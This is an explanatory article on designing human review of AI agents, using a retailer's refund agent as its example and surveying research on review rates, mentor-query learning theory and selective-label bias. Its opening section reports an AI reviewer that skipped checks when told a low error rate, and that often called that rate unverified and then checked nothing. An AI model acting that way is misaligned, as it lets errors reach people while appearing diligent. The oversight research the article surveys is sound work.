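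When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose, but in 96% of cases it looked up either none or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up every figure in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. Effort did not rise gradually the way it does in the model. The experiment also could not show that a fixed share of errors gets through, because the reviewer always found the planted error when it looked up all nine figures.

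Overconfidence had the predicted effect. Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate in 40 briefs was 3%, when it was actually 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of them and let a wrong figure through in 22.5%, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing.

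This matters when an operator tells an AI reviewer how reliable a system is. After a bad update, last month's error rate may be far below the current one, and the reviewer may stop checking when it should check more carefully. However, the experiment tested only one reviewer model, with its costs stated explicitly, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

Checking can also be a waste. In 140 briefs without planted errors, the drafting model made no mistakes. Having the reviewer check 20 of these cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, took 3.2 times as long and corrected nothing. The 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1%, under the 4.5% at which full checking became worth its cost.

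### Setting a reliability target

Many organisations can't put a price on a failure, so they set a target instead, such as 76% of cases handled correctly. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much targeted review such a target requires. Sixteen AI agents each answered 750 questions about hospital records and stated their confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a person. The researchers chose the threshold using half the cases and tested it on the rest.

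The amount of review needed depended on how well a model's confidence identified its wrong answers, as well as on its accuracy. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but Sonnet's confidence was the better guide to its errors. To meet the 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet's. Gemini 3.1 Pro used so few confidence levels that no threshold chosen in advance met the target without sending every answer to a person.

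Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would resolve 90% of the cases correctly, rather than having people review the answers. They then repeated the calculation with other values, for 31 targets and all 16 agents.

| Cases that reviewers are assumed to resolve correctly | Average share of cases that people review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
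| 100% | 38.9% |

With reviewers who were right 80% of the time, 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target required a person to review every case. With reviewers who were right 90% of the time, no policy in this study could exceed 90% reliability, because the agents' unreviewed answers were right less than 90% of the time at every threshold.

When reviewers are weak, an operator needs more reviews to reach a fixed target because each one corrects less. But under the price-based rule for a single document, fewer cases are worth reviewing because the chance of error after review is higher. A retailer that sets a target without measuring its reviewers could therefore pay for a lot of review that costs more than it saves. If the system keeps learning, the retailer also has to repeat the measurement, since Chatrath and colleagues require a new test on fresh runs after any material change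 to the agent.

### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Whether an AI system is worth using depends on how the cost of checking its work compares with the cost of doing that work by hand. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured one part of this, the share of output that people would have to check. It tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial firms, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling accounts, with a target of leaving at most 1% of the output wrong.

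A plain tool that stated no confidence required review of all its output, because a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the error target was met on new cases in 17 of 20 tests. With a second pass in which the model checked its own work, the share fell to 44%, but the process took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and met the target in only 16 of 20 tests. Someone who already knew where the errors were could have met the target for the plain tool by checking only 37.5% of its output, so estimates made with hindsight can be far too optimistic.

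Ahuja argues that if checking takes much less time than producing, as when someone confirms a fee against a contract, a tool is worth using even if people check everything. If checking takes nearly as long as making the decision, it isn't. Ahuja did not time human reviewers, but Lijo reports times for GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. According to Lijo, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review an AI's attempt. If people review every attempt, even an instant and perfect AI can make this work at most 3.7 times as fast.

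For refunds, the cost of reviewing a decision relative to handling the claim depends on how staff review. To guard against automation bias, they can decide each claim from the order record before seeing what the agent did, but this takes almost as much work as handling the claim themselves. Reviewing every decision this way would cancel the saving from having an agent. Reviewing 0.35% of decisions this way costs roughly 0.35% as much as having people handle every claim.

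## Whether the need for review fades as the system learns

After a few months, staff have judged thousands of the refund agent's decisions, and most new claims resemble old ones. Christiano argued that some random review should continue even then, but gave no rate. Learning theorists have studied the closely related question of how rare "mentor queries" can become before an agent stops being safe. In a mentor query, the agent asks a trusted person what they would do in its situation.

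### A model in which one mistake can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues divide time into T rounds. In each round the agent sees an input, such as a refund claim, and either acts or queries the mentor. After a query, the mentor's choice takes effect and the agent learns what it was. A query is therefore more like handing over a case before the decision than having the decision reviewed later.

A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all T rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent tries to maximize this product. Even a one-in-a-million risk in each round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds.

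Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds without a fatal mistake, minus the agent's. If the mentor's probability is 99% and the agent's is 95%, the regret is four percentage points. In most learning theory, only the average regret per round has to shrink towards zero, which still allows a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor to shrink towards zero as T grows. Because regret compares the agent with the mentor, an agent with low regret can still be unsafe if the mentor is careless.

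The agent never observes payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to apply an answer to a different case. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. For any two inputs x and x′,

|payoff in x of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

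where L is a fixed number. If staff paid a claim for $60 headphones, paying a nearly identical claim for $61 can't be much more dangerous than doing whatever staff would have done.

### Why queries cannot always become rare

Local generalisation alone doesn't make it safe for an agent to ask its mentor for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, the worst-case regret rises to 1. In that worst case, the mentor would be certain to avoid catastrophe, but the agent is almost certain to cause one.

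The proof uses an environment where each input is a random point on a line from 0 to 1. The line is divided into many equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there, so the system learns nothing about other sections from the mentor's answer in one. The right action is always safe. The wrong one is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it is as dangerous as local generalisation allows.

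Suppose the agent makes 2,000 queries in 1,000,000 rounds, which matches the retailer's weekly review capacity, and the line has 4,000 sections.

- At least 2,000 sections never receive a query.
- About 500,000 inputs fall in those sections. The agent can only guess there, so about 250,000 of its actions are wrong.
- If L is 1, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 16,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.
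- The chance of getting through all the rounds is therefore about e^(−15.6), or one in six million.

With twice as many sections as queries, this chance is roughly e^(−1/(32q)), where q is the share of rounds with a query. It is 73% when q is 10% and 4% when q is 1%, and it approaches zero as q does. Plaut and colleagues' proof uses a different number of sections but the same reasoning. The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask once in each. With as many sections as rounds, wrong actions become so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of getting through.

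Knowing L and every future input in advance would not help the agent, because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn. Few real policies are that arbitrary, but a retailer that grows by adding product lines, each with its own return rules, faces a mild version of this problem. The agent learns nothing about mattresses from answers about headphones, and the number of separate rules rises with the number of claims.

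### An algorithm that combines random and targeted queries

Queries can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, suppose each policy in a class pays every claim below some cutoff, and the cutoff differs between policies. Some of these policies pay a $50 claim and others refuse it, but none pays a $50 claim while refusing a $20 one. The same limit applies to any two claims, so the VC dimension is 1. In the environment with unrelated sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which has no upper limit.

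The proof needs only a finite VC dimension if the inputs are random enough that they can't concentrate on a few awkward cases. If an adversary may choose every input, the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for simple payment thresholds.

Before the first round, the operator draws up a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight. Each round then goes as follows:

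1. With probability p, the agent queries the mentor, whatever the case looks like. Candidates that disagree with the mentor lose weight.
2. If it made no random query, it draws one candidate, with heavier candidates more likely, and checks what that candidate would do.
3. If no stored case with the same answer lies within a set distance of the present one, the agent queries the mentor and stores the case and the answer.
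4. If there is such a case, the agent does what the candidate would do.

The algorithm combines random and targeted review. Random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, because a wrong candidate loses weight even if its mistakes look ordinary. Queries about unfamiliar cases limit the harm of each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor chose the same action in a similar case. The total extra risk is at most the number of mistakes times the greatest harm one mistake can do, so the guarantee depends on both kinds of query.

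These rough figures are for a million rounds with inputs described by a single number, and they leave out constants and logarithms. The agent makes random queries in 10% of rounds, or 100,000, which limits it to about 100 mistakes. The distance threshold is 0.0001, so when L is 1, each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001 and the total extra risk is at most 1%. Unfamiliar cases add up to about 10,000 more queries.

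### How slowly the share falls

If n numbers describe each input, the number of queries for help over T rounds grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the limit on regret, or extra risk, shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)). With one number per input, queries grow as T^(5/6), which is 100,000 in a million rounds, or 10%. With ten, they grow as T^(41/42), which is about 720,000 in a million rounds, or 72%, and the limit on the extra risk is still 52%.

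The more numbers each input contains, the more stored cases the agent needs, because it must have one near every new case. To have one within a distance of 0.1, it needs about ten stored cases when the input is one number and about ten billion when it is ten numbers. With ten numbers per input, the share of rounds with a query would fall to 10% only in a run of 10^42 rounds. The retailer's staff can handle queries on only 0.2% of decisions. Even with one number per input, reaching that share would require a run of about 16 million billion decisions, which would take 300 million years at a million decisions a week.

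The share of cases the algorithm queries doesn't fall much during a run. The probability p of a random query stays constant, and only queries about unfamiliar cases become rarer as the store fills up. When theorists say that the query rate goes to zero, they mean that an operator who plans a longer run can choose a smaller p from the start.

These figures are upper limits for one algorithm in the worst case, so a real system might need far fewer queries. The full formulas also multiply the extra risk by L and by the VC dimension of the policy class. If that dimension is 100, the 1% limit above becomes 100% and no longer rules out any level of risk.

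### When actions change what comes next

The model so far assesses the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. In practice, an action can affect which situations come later. If the refund agent wrongly closes a loyal customer's account, the retailer loses that customer's future orders, and good decisions about other customers won't bring them back. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to such environments. An agent can't learn safely there by trial and error alone. If one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, the agent can't find out which is which without risking low rewards forever.

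The extension requires the agent to earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This is stricter than some earlier definitions of regret, which measure only whether the agent did as well as possible from wherever it ended up. Under those definitions, an agent that ruined the business on the first day could still score well.

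The proof shows that an algorithm good enough at avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without modification. Roughly, the argument treats leaving the mentor's path as the catastrophe. If the chance of ever leaving it is δ, and an algorithm that leaves loses at most the rewards of all T rounds, the expected loss is at most about δ × T. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero as δ does.

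The extension also needs fewer queries than the original algorithm, partly because it has a better limit on the number of mistakes, proportional to 1/p instead of 1/p². The table compares the two over a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers that describe each input | Original: rounds with a query | Original: limit on extra risk | Extension: rounds with a query | Extension: limit on extra risk |
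|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 53% | 53% |

These results come from settings with convenient formulas. When each input is a single number, other settings do better, limiting the extra risk to about 1/p times the distance threshold. If the retailer replaced its 2,000 weekly reviews with 1,000 random queries and 1,000 queries about unfamiliar claims, with p at 0.1% and a threshold of 0.001, the limit would be 1,000 × 0.001, or 100%. Ten times as many queries of each kind would lower it to 100 × 0.0001, or 1%. So even for very simple claims, the retailer would need ten times the staff to get a useful guarantee from this theory.

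Plaut and colleagues call their limits "only barely sublinear" when inputs are complex, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect a set of existing examples would help a lot, since their agent starts with no prior knowledge. A retailer usually has such examples, in the form of years of claims that its staff decided by hand.

### Fewer queries with stronger assumptions

Earlier researchers gave the agent a list of hypotheses about the world or the mentor, each with a probability that the agent updates as evidence arrives. The agent asks for help when hypotheses it still considers plausible differ on something important. This Bayesian approach doesn't require a measure of distance between cases.

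Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can let an advisor choose any action for it. The agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might have taken the same action. It can do almost as well as the best possible policy even with a mediocre advisor, provided the advisor never takes an action that does permanent damage and sometimes takes the best one. The limit on the number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a million rounds. But it also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5, so a hundred hypotheses multiply it by at least 1,000. The proof requires a finite number of hypotheses, situations and actions.

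*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses. The agent considers the most probable ones, which might make up 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. For any event that has never happened, such as a bulk refund of a year's orders, one hypothesis is that all rewards stop once it does. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking that hypothesis seriously and leaves the event to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause such an event, that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. They don't show how fast that probability falls, and in general nobody could compute what the agent should do.

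*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a mentor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the mentor assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. In a toy example, the agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of the mentor. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. That is about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run that called for a recommendation, since most steps involved no client.

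The system in this example needed little help, but the theorem's worst-case guarantee was too loose to predict this. The theorem limits the sum, over all steps, of the query probability cubed. If all the models start out equally likely, that limit is about 10^50, although the sum over 32,768 steps could never exceed 32,768. However, the agent's list included the true policy. All three Bayesian results need this assumption in some form, and Cohen and colleagues consider it infeasible in many real settings.

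### The assumptions in practice

The mentor in these models always answers according to a fixed policy, and the agent's safety is measured against that policy. Real reviewers disagree and miss faults, and the agent may apply their mistakes to similar claims. A query takes about as much work as handling the claim by hand, so querying 10% of claims would take about a tenth of the work of handling them all by hand.

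The operator must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. This seems possible for the written part of a refund policy, but it is much harder for the judgement an experienced reviewer uses to spot an edited photograph. Retraining a neural network also differs from running the algorithm above, which only shifts weight between fixed candidates. A weekly update can break behaviour that was previously correct.

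The measure of distance between inputs may be the weakest point. A genuine receipt and a good forgery look almost the same but call for opposite decisions, and fraudsters work to make their claims resemble honest ones. If paying a forged claim does serious harm, local generalisation fails unless the distance measure already separates forgeries from genuine receipts. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, the agent can't avoid catastrophe with few queries, even when the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are random. In the extension, they compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

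Finally, the operator has to choose p and the distance threshold for a planned number of rounds. If each input is a single number, planning for a year of 52 million refund decisions would put the query share at about 5% and limit the extra risk to 0.3%. If the retailer started afresh with every weekly update, the share would stay at 10%, and the weekly limits of 1% would allow an extra risk of up to 41% over the year. An operator who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can plan for a short period and keep doubling it, but the limits are weakest for the short periods at the start, when a catastrophe would be just as irreversible as later.

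### When the right answer changes

Long plans make sense only if the mentor's answers stay valid. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's answer to a given case never changes. Cohen and colleagues allow it to change over time, but only in a way that one of the agent's hypotheses already describes.

Suppose the retailer shortens its return window from 60 days to 30. A claim made on day 45 resembles stored claims for which the answer was to pay, so the distance rule doesn't trigger a query. Random queries would reveal the change, but only after a long delay if their rate had fallen. Even then the agent would adapt slowly, because the weights reflect its whole history. If 500 earlier random queries supported paying these claims, the agent would need about 500 with the opposite answer to give the old and new policies equal weight.

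The retailer knows when it changes its own policy and can reset the agent. Unannounced changes, such as a new kind of fraud or staff gradually becoming stricter, are more dangerous.

In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) study learning when the correct rule can change each round, but each new rule disagrees with the previous one on only a limited share of cases. For one simple class of rules, they prove that a learner can make its mistake rate approach zero if and only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If change continues at a steady rate, the learner will keep making some mistakes even if it sees the correct answer after every round.

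Their algorithms for steady drift work in batches and learn each batch's rule afresh. A long batch suffers because the rule changes by up to Δ × M over M rounds. A short one suffers because it contains too little data, which causes an error of about d/M, where d is the VC dimension. The two are equal when M is √(d/Δ). The learner needs roughly d labels per batch, so it requests labels in a share of about

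d/M = √(dΔ)

of all rounds, and its error rate is about the same. This share depends on how fast the rule changes and doesn't fall as the system gets older. Hanneke and colleagues prove only that this many labels are enough, so a better algorithm might need fewer. But no algorithm could let the share fall to zero under steady drift and stay accurate, because ever more change would build up between one label and the next.

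Suppose the right answer changes for 0.1% of refund claims each week. Spread over a million decisions, this makes Δ one in a billion. If d is 10, the formula gives a share of 0.01%, or 100 labels a week. The exact result also includes a logarithmic factor, which raises this to about 8,000, and unknown constants, so the retailer can't use the formula to set its budget. The formula is more useful for showing how the budget should respond to drift. Four times as much drift requires about twice as many labels, the same square-root relationship as in the cost model for random review. Hanneke and colleagues prove the result for rules that divide cases with a flat boundary and for evenly spread inputs, and they treat all mistakes as equally harmful.

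The retailer can measure part of this drift. Every ten weeks, it could give staff 500 old claims with the earlier decisions hidden and count how many answers have changed. Some will differ because reviewers are inconsistent, so staff would also need to judge some claims twice in the same week to measure that inconsistency. If 1% of answers changed beyond that level, standards would be moving by about 0.1% a week, and it would be too early to let random review fade. A low figure would be weaker evidence that review could fade, because old claims contain no examples of new kinds of fraud.

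## How the choice of what to review distorts the training data

The refund agent learns from the labels that reviews produce, so the rule for choosing which actions to review also shapes its training data. Suppose the retailer spends 1,500 of its 2,000 weekly reviews on flagged actions and 500 on unflagged ones, drawing at random within each group. Staff will find about 300 failures among the flagged actions and, on average, 0.5 among the unflagged ones. About 15% of the reviewed actions are then failures, compared with 0.3% of all actions. If the retailer trains the agent on these labels without adjustment, failures will be 50 times as common in the training data as in the agent's actual work, and the agent may become far too likely to treat ordinary claims as suspicious.

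### Weighting each label

The usual correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each label as one divided by its review probability:

estimated failures = sum over reviewed actions of (label / review probability),

where the label is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable action. An action with a 15% chance of review drops out of the sum 85% of the time and counts as 1/0.15, or 6.67, the rest of the time. On average it counts exactly once, and so does every other action that has some chance of review.

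| | Actions | Reviews | Review probability | Weight per label | Failures found, on average | Estimated failures, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% | 6.67 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 1,980 | 0.5 | 990 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | | | 300.5 | 2,990 |

The estimate is right on average but rarely right in any one week. In 61% of weeks, staff find no failures among the 500 unflagged actions they review, and the estimate is about 2,000. In another 30%, they find one, which counts as 1,980 failures and raises the estimate to about 3,980. A reviewer's mistake on an unflagged action is also multiplied by 1,980. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of good actions as failures, the unflagged sample alone would add nearly 9,900 failures that never happened.

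The way the retailer divides the reviews affects how much the estimate varies. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the weekly estimate, a measure of its typical error.

| Reviews of flagged actions | Reviews of unflagged actions | Failures found per week | Typical error in the estimate of 2,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 200 | 360 | 2,200 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 300 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 102 | 830 |
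| 230 | 1,770 | 48 | 790 |

The last row is the split already shown to be best for measurement. The split in the row above is almost as precise and finds twice as many failures, so a retailer that cares about both measuring and finding failures has little reason to choose the last one.

Averaging ten weeks of estimates would cut the typical error of the 1,500/500 split to about 440, but by then the retailer would have updated the agent nine times. Capping the weights at 100 would make the estimate steadier, with a typical error of about 125, but it would then average 2,050, which is wrong. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-checking system at Pinterest whose operators cap extreme weights in this way and compare the result with unweighted figures as a sanity check.

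The weights can be used in training as well as measurement. The training program multiplies each example's influence by its weight, so one unflagged failure affects the agent as much as 297 flagged ones. That can make training unstable, and it isn't always necessary. If the agent's inputs include everything that determined an action's chance of review, then among actions with the same inputs, reviewed and unreviewed ones fail equally often. A flexible enough model with enough labels could then learn the correct failure rates without weights, 20% for flagged actions and 0.1% for unflagged ones, provided that its inputs show which actions the monitor flagged. Without that information, it will learn something closer to 15% for all actions.

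The choice of what to review can also distort estimates of a model's accuracy. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model whose true accuracy was 75%. It appeared to be 63% when labels came mostly from hard cases and 85% when they came mostly from easy ones. Weighting brought both figures back to 75%. Flagged refunds are mostly hard cases, so an unweighted score would understate the accuracy of the retailer's agent.

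### Actions with no chance of review

Weighting cannot correct for actions that had no chance of being reviewed. If the retailer uses all 2,000 reviews on flagged actions, there are no labels from unflagged actions to weight, so the estimate is about 2,000 failures every week whether the unflagged actions contain 990 failures or 100,000.

Some rules that look random have the same gap. The retailer might choose reviews by lottery, giving more suspicious actions better odds, but exclude any action below a minimum suspicion score. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) analyses a similar design, in which a fast predictor decides which proposed actions a system carries out and then trains on their results. Making the lottery more even helps only among candidates that pass the cutoff. Those below it still have zero probability of being chosen, so if the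 predictor wrongly gives a candidate a low score, the system never gets a result that could correct it. The paper proposes a minimum probability for every candidate and describes this as the problem in its framework most in need of theory.

Operators sometimes label unreviewed actions by treating silence as approval. If the retailer labelled every unreviewed action "acceptable", it would mislabel about 2,690 failures a week, nine for every failure that staff had labelled correctly. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, studied this practice at the bank J.P. Morgan, where users can correct a program that sorts emails or flags transactions. A user who says nothing may agree, or may be too busy to respond. Their method estimates how often each user is too busy from how often that user leaves probable errors uncorrected, and gives the user's silence less weight the more often they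 are busy. In simulations, it recovered the true labels better than standard methods for combining people's answers, which treated silence as agreement.

Customer complaints are even more one-sided. Customers often complain when the agent refuses an honest claim, but never when it pays a dishonest one. If complaints were the only labels the retailer got without review, training on them would push the agent towards paying every claim.

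### Selective labels in bail and lending

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a name that comes from work on American bail decisions by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues in 2017. A risk score meant to predict whether defendants will miss their trial can be trained only on the outcomes of those who were released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a defendant who can't pay the bail a judge sets stays in jail, with no chance to skip the trial or commit a new crime outside. Lenders have the same problem, since a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

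The bail researchers avoided part of the problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges are more lenient than others. Their "contraction" method starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. An algorithm picks some of them to detain, until as few remain free as under a stricter judge. The researchers then compare the records of those still free with the records of those the stricter judge released. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this showed that algorithms can do better than some judges. The comparison does not cover defendants whom even the lenient judge would have detained.

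*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections fail for those defendants, because some have practically no chance of release and may not even be eligible for bail. It proposes trusting the experts where they consistently agree and using their prediction as the missing label. This is reasonable if the experts are right. For the refund agent, it would mean assuming that the monitor is right about the actions it never flags, but the retailer wants to find out whether it is.

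Bail and loan data also leave out information that people act on. Judges see a defendant's manner in court, and loan applicants know things about their own finances that no file contains. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such information when it affects both the decision and the outcome leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. Selection probabilities estimated from the files will be wrong. A retailer doesn't have to estimate them if a random number generator picks the reviews and the log stores each action's probability at the time of the draw. It loses this advantage if staff are allowed to swap a tedious case for a more interesting one.

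A change in the review rule can also look like a change in the agent. If the retailer moved its 500 random reviews to flagged actions, the failure rate among reviewed actions would rise from 15% to 20% even though the agent had not changed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labels can make the relation between a case's features and its outcome appear to shift in this way. The retailer can use the stored probabilities to distinguish a change in the review rule from a change in the agent.

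### A model that learns only from the cases it accepts

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use a small example to show how far selective labels can mislead a model. In lending terms, there are two kinds of applicant, x = 1 and x = −1. Ninety percent of applicants have x = −1, and all applicants would repay.

The bank's model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum B. It estimates the probability of repayment as σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the bank lends when that probability is at least 50%. A positive θ therefore raises the estimate for the first kind of applicant and lowers it for the second. Training minimises the log loss, which penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the actual outcome.

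With labels for everyone, the average loss is

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The loss over all applicants rises with θ throughout the allowed range, so the best choice is θ = 0. The model then gives everyone a 50% chance, and the bank lends to all of them. If the bank instead starts with any θ above 0, it lends only to applicants with x = 1. All of them repay, so the loss on those cases is log(1 + e^(−θ)). This loss falls as θ rises, so the next round of training sets θ to B, the allowed value farthest from the best choice.

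If B is 5, the retrained model gives 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. Its average loss over all applicants is 4.5, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. The model looks nearly perfect on the accepted cases, and further retraining does not change it.

The example works partly because the model has only one number to adjust, so it applies whatever it learns about one group in reverse to the other. A larger model could treat the groups separately, but it would still have no data on the second group and would have to guess.

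Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the bank does have. For each one, the bank sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of repayment. Accepted applicants enter training with their real labels. Each rejected applicant enters with a pessimistic loss,

loss if the applicant defaults + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where Δ is the loss if the applicant repays minus the loss if the applicant defaults. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for whichever limit would make the model look worse. The method therefore discourages confident predictions about people whose outcomes nobody has seen.

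Even if the bank knows nothing and sets l = 0 and u = 1, the new loss helps a great deal in the two-group example. Minimising it gives a θ of about 0.1 instead of B, and the model now gives the second group a 47% chance of repaying. This prediction is less confident, but it is still below 50%, so the bank keeps rejecting the group and never gets their labels.

Narrower limits require an assumption about how quickly the probability of repayment can change between similar applicants. If that probability can change by at most 0.15 per unit of distance, an applicant close to many accepted applicants must be nearly as likely to repay as they are. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, a lender using this assumption performed nearly as well as one with every label, and came closer to it than a lender trained only on accepted applicants. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly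 helped the lender trained only on accepted applicants.

The researchers supplied the figure of 0.15 in their main tests, and the method still worked reasonably well when it was 50% too high or too low. A lender with a fixed cutoff can't estimate this figure from accepted cases. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from data, they used a small set of applicants accepted at random, so even this remedy depends on some random selection.

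### The loop over several updates

A round of selective labels distorts one model update, and the distortion can grow because the updated model influences what people review next. Suppose half of the retailer's flagged actions involve electronics, with a failure rate of 21%, and half involve clothing, with a failure rate of 19%. Each week, the retailer divides its 1,500 targeted reviews in proportion to the failures staff found in each category the week before. The table leaves out chance variation.

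| Updates so far | Electronics reviews | Clothing reviews | Electronics failures found | Clothing failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 750 | 158 | 143 |
| 10 | 1,097 | 403 | 230 | 77 |
| 25 | 1,386 | 114 | 291 | 22 |
| 50 | 1,490 | 10 | 313 | 2 |

After a year, the record contains over 100 times as many failures for electronics claims as for clothing claims, although the true failure rates, 21% and 19%, differ only by a factor of 1.1. Dividing the failures by the number of reviews in each category recovers these rates on average, but ten clothing reviews a week are too few to measure the clothing rate well. It is better to correct the counts from the start, before the clothing reviews have dwindled.

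Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a similar result for software that decides where police patrol. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, and the chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far. Officers record crimes only in the area they visit. If the true crime rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. If the rates are identical, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the starting records, so the software never learns that the areas are alike.

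They then simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The district with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, in proportion to its share of crime, but it ended up with all of them. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Customer complaints might similarly reduce the error in the retailer's system, though they are biased towards refused claims.

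Police can correct this distortion by discarding records in proportion to how often officers visit each area. If officers spend 90% of their days in area A and 10% in area B, the police drop 90% of the incidents found in A and 10% of those in B. The kept records then arrive at 0.9 × 0.1 times A's crime rate and 0.1 × 0.9 times B's, so the difference in visits cancels out. Weighting the records achieves the same correction without discarding data. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected software settled around the right split, although its predictions remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and say that the correction might fail otherwise. The retailer would similarly have to assume that reviewers are equally good at spotting failures in every category.

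A loop can also run the other way, when acting on a correct warning prevents the outcome that would have confirmed it. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) discuss a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of them fall ill. A new score trained on those outcomes would rate these women as low-risk, and doctors who relied on it would stop treating them. The same could happen with the refund monitor if staff stopped bad refunds before payment and the log kept only the final, corrected decision. A monitor retrained on that log would learn to rate suspicious claims as safe. The retailer can prevent this by storing the agent's original decision next to the correction.

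### Withholding an alert or a score at random

Doctors can't fix their records that way, because no one can observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose leaving a random group of patients without a score, treating them according to ordinary good practice, and training the next score only on their data. The group has to be large enough to train a good score, but everyone in it goes without the score's benefit.

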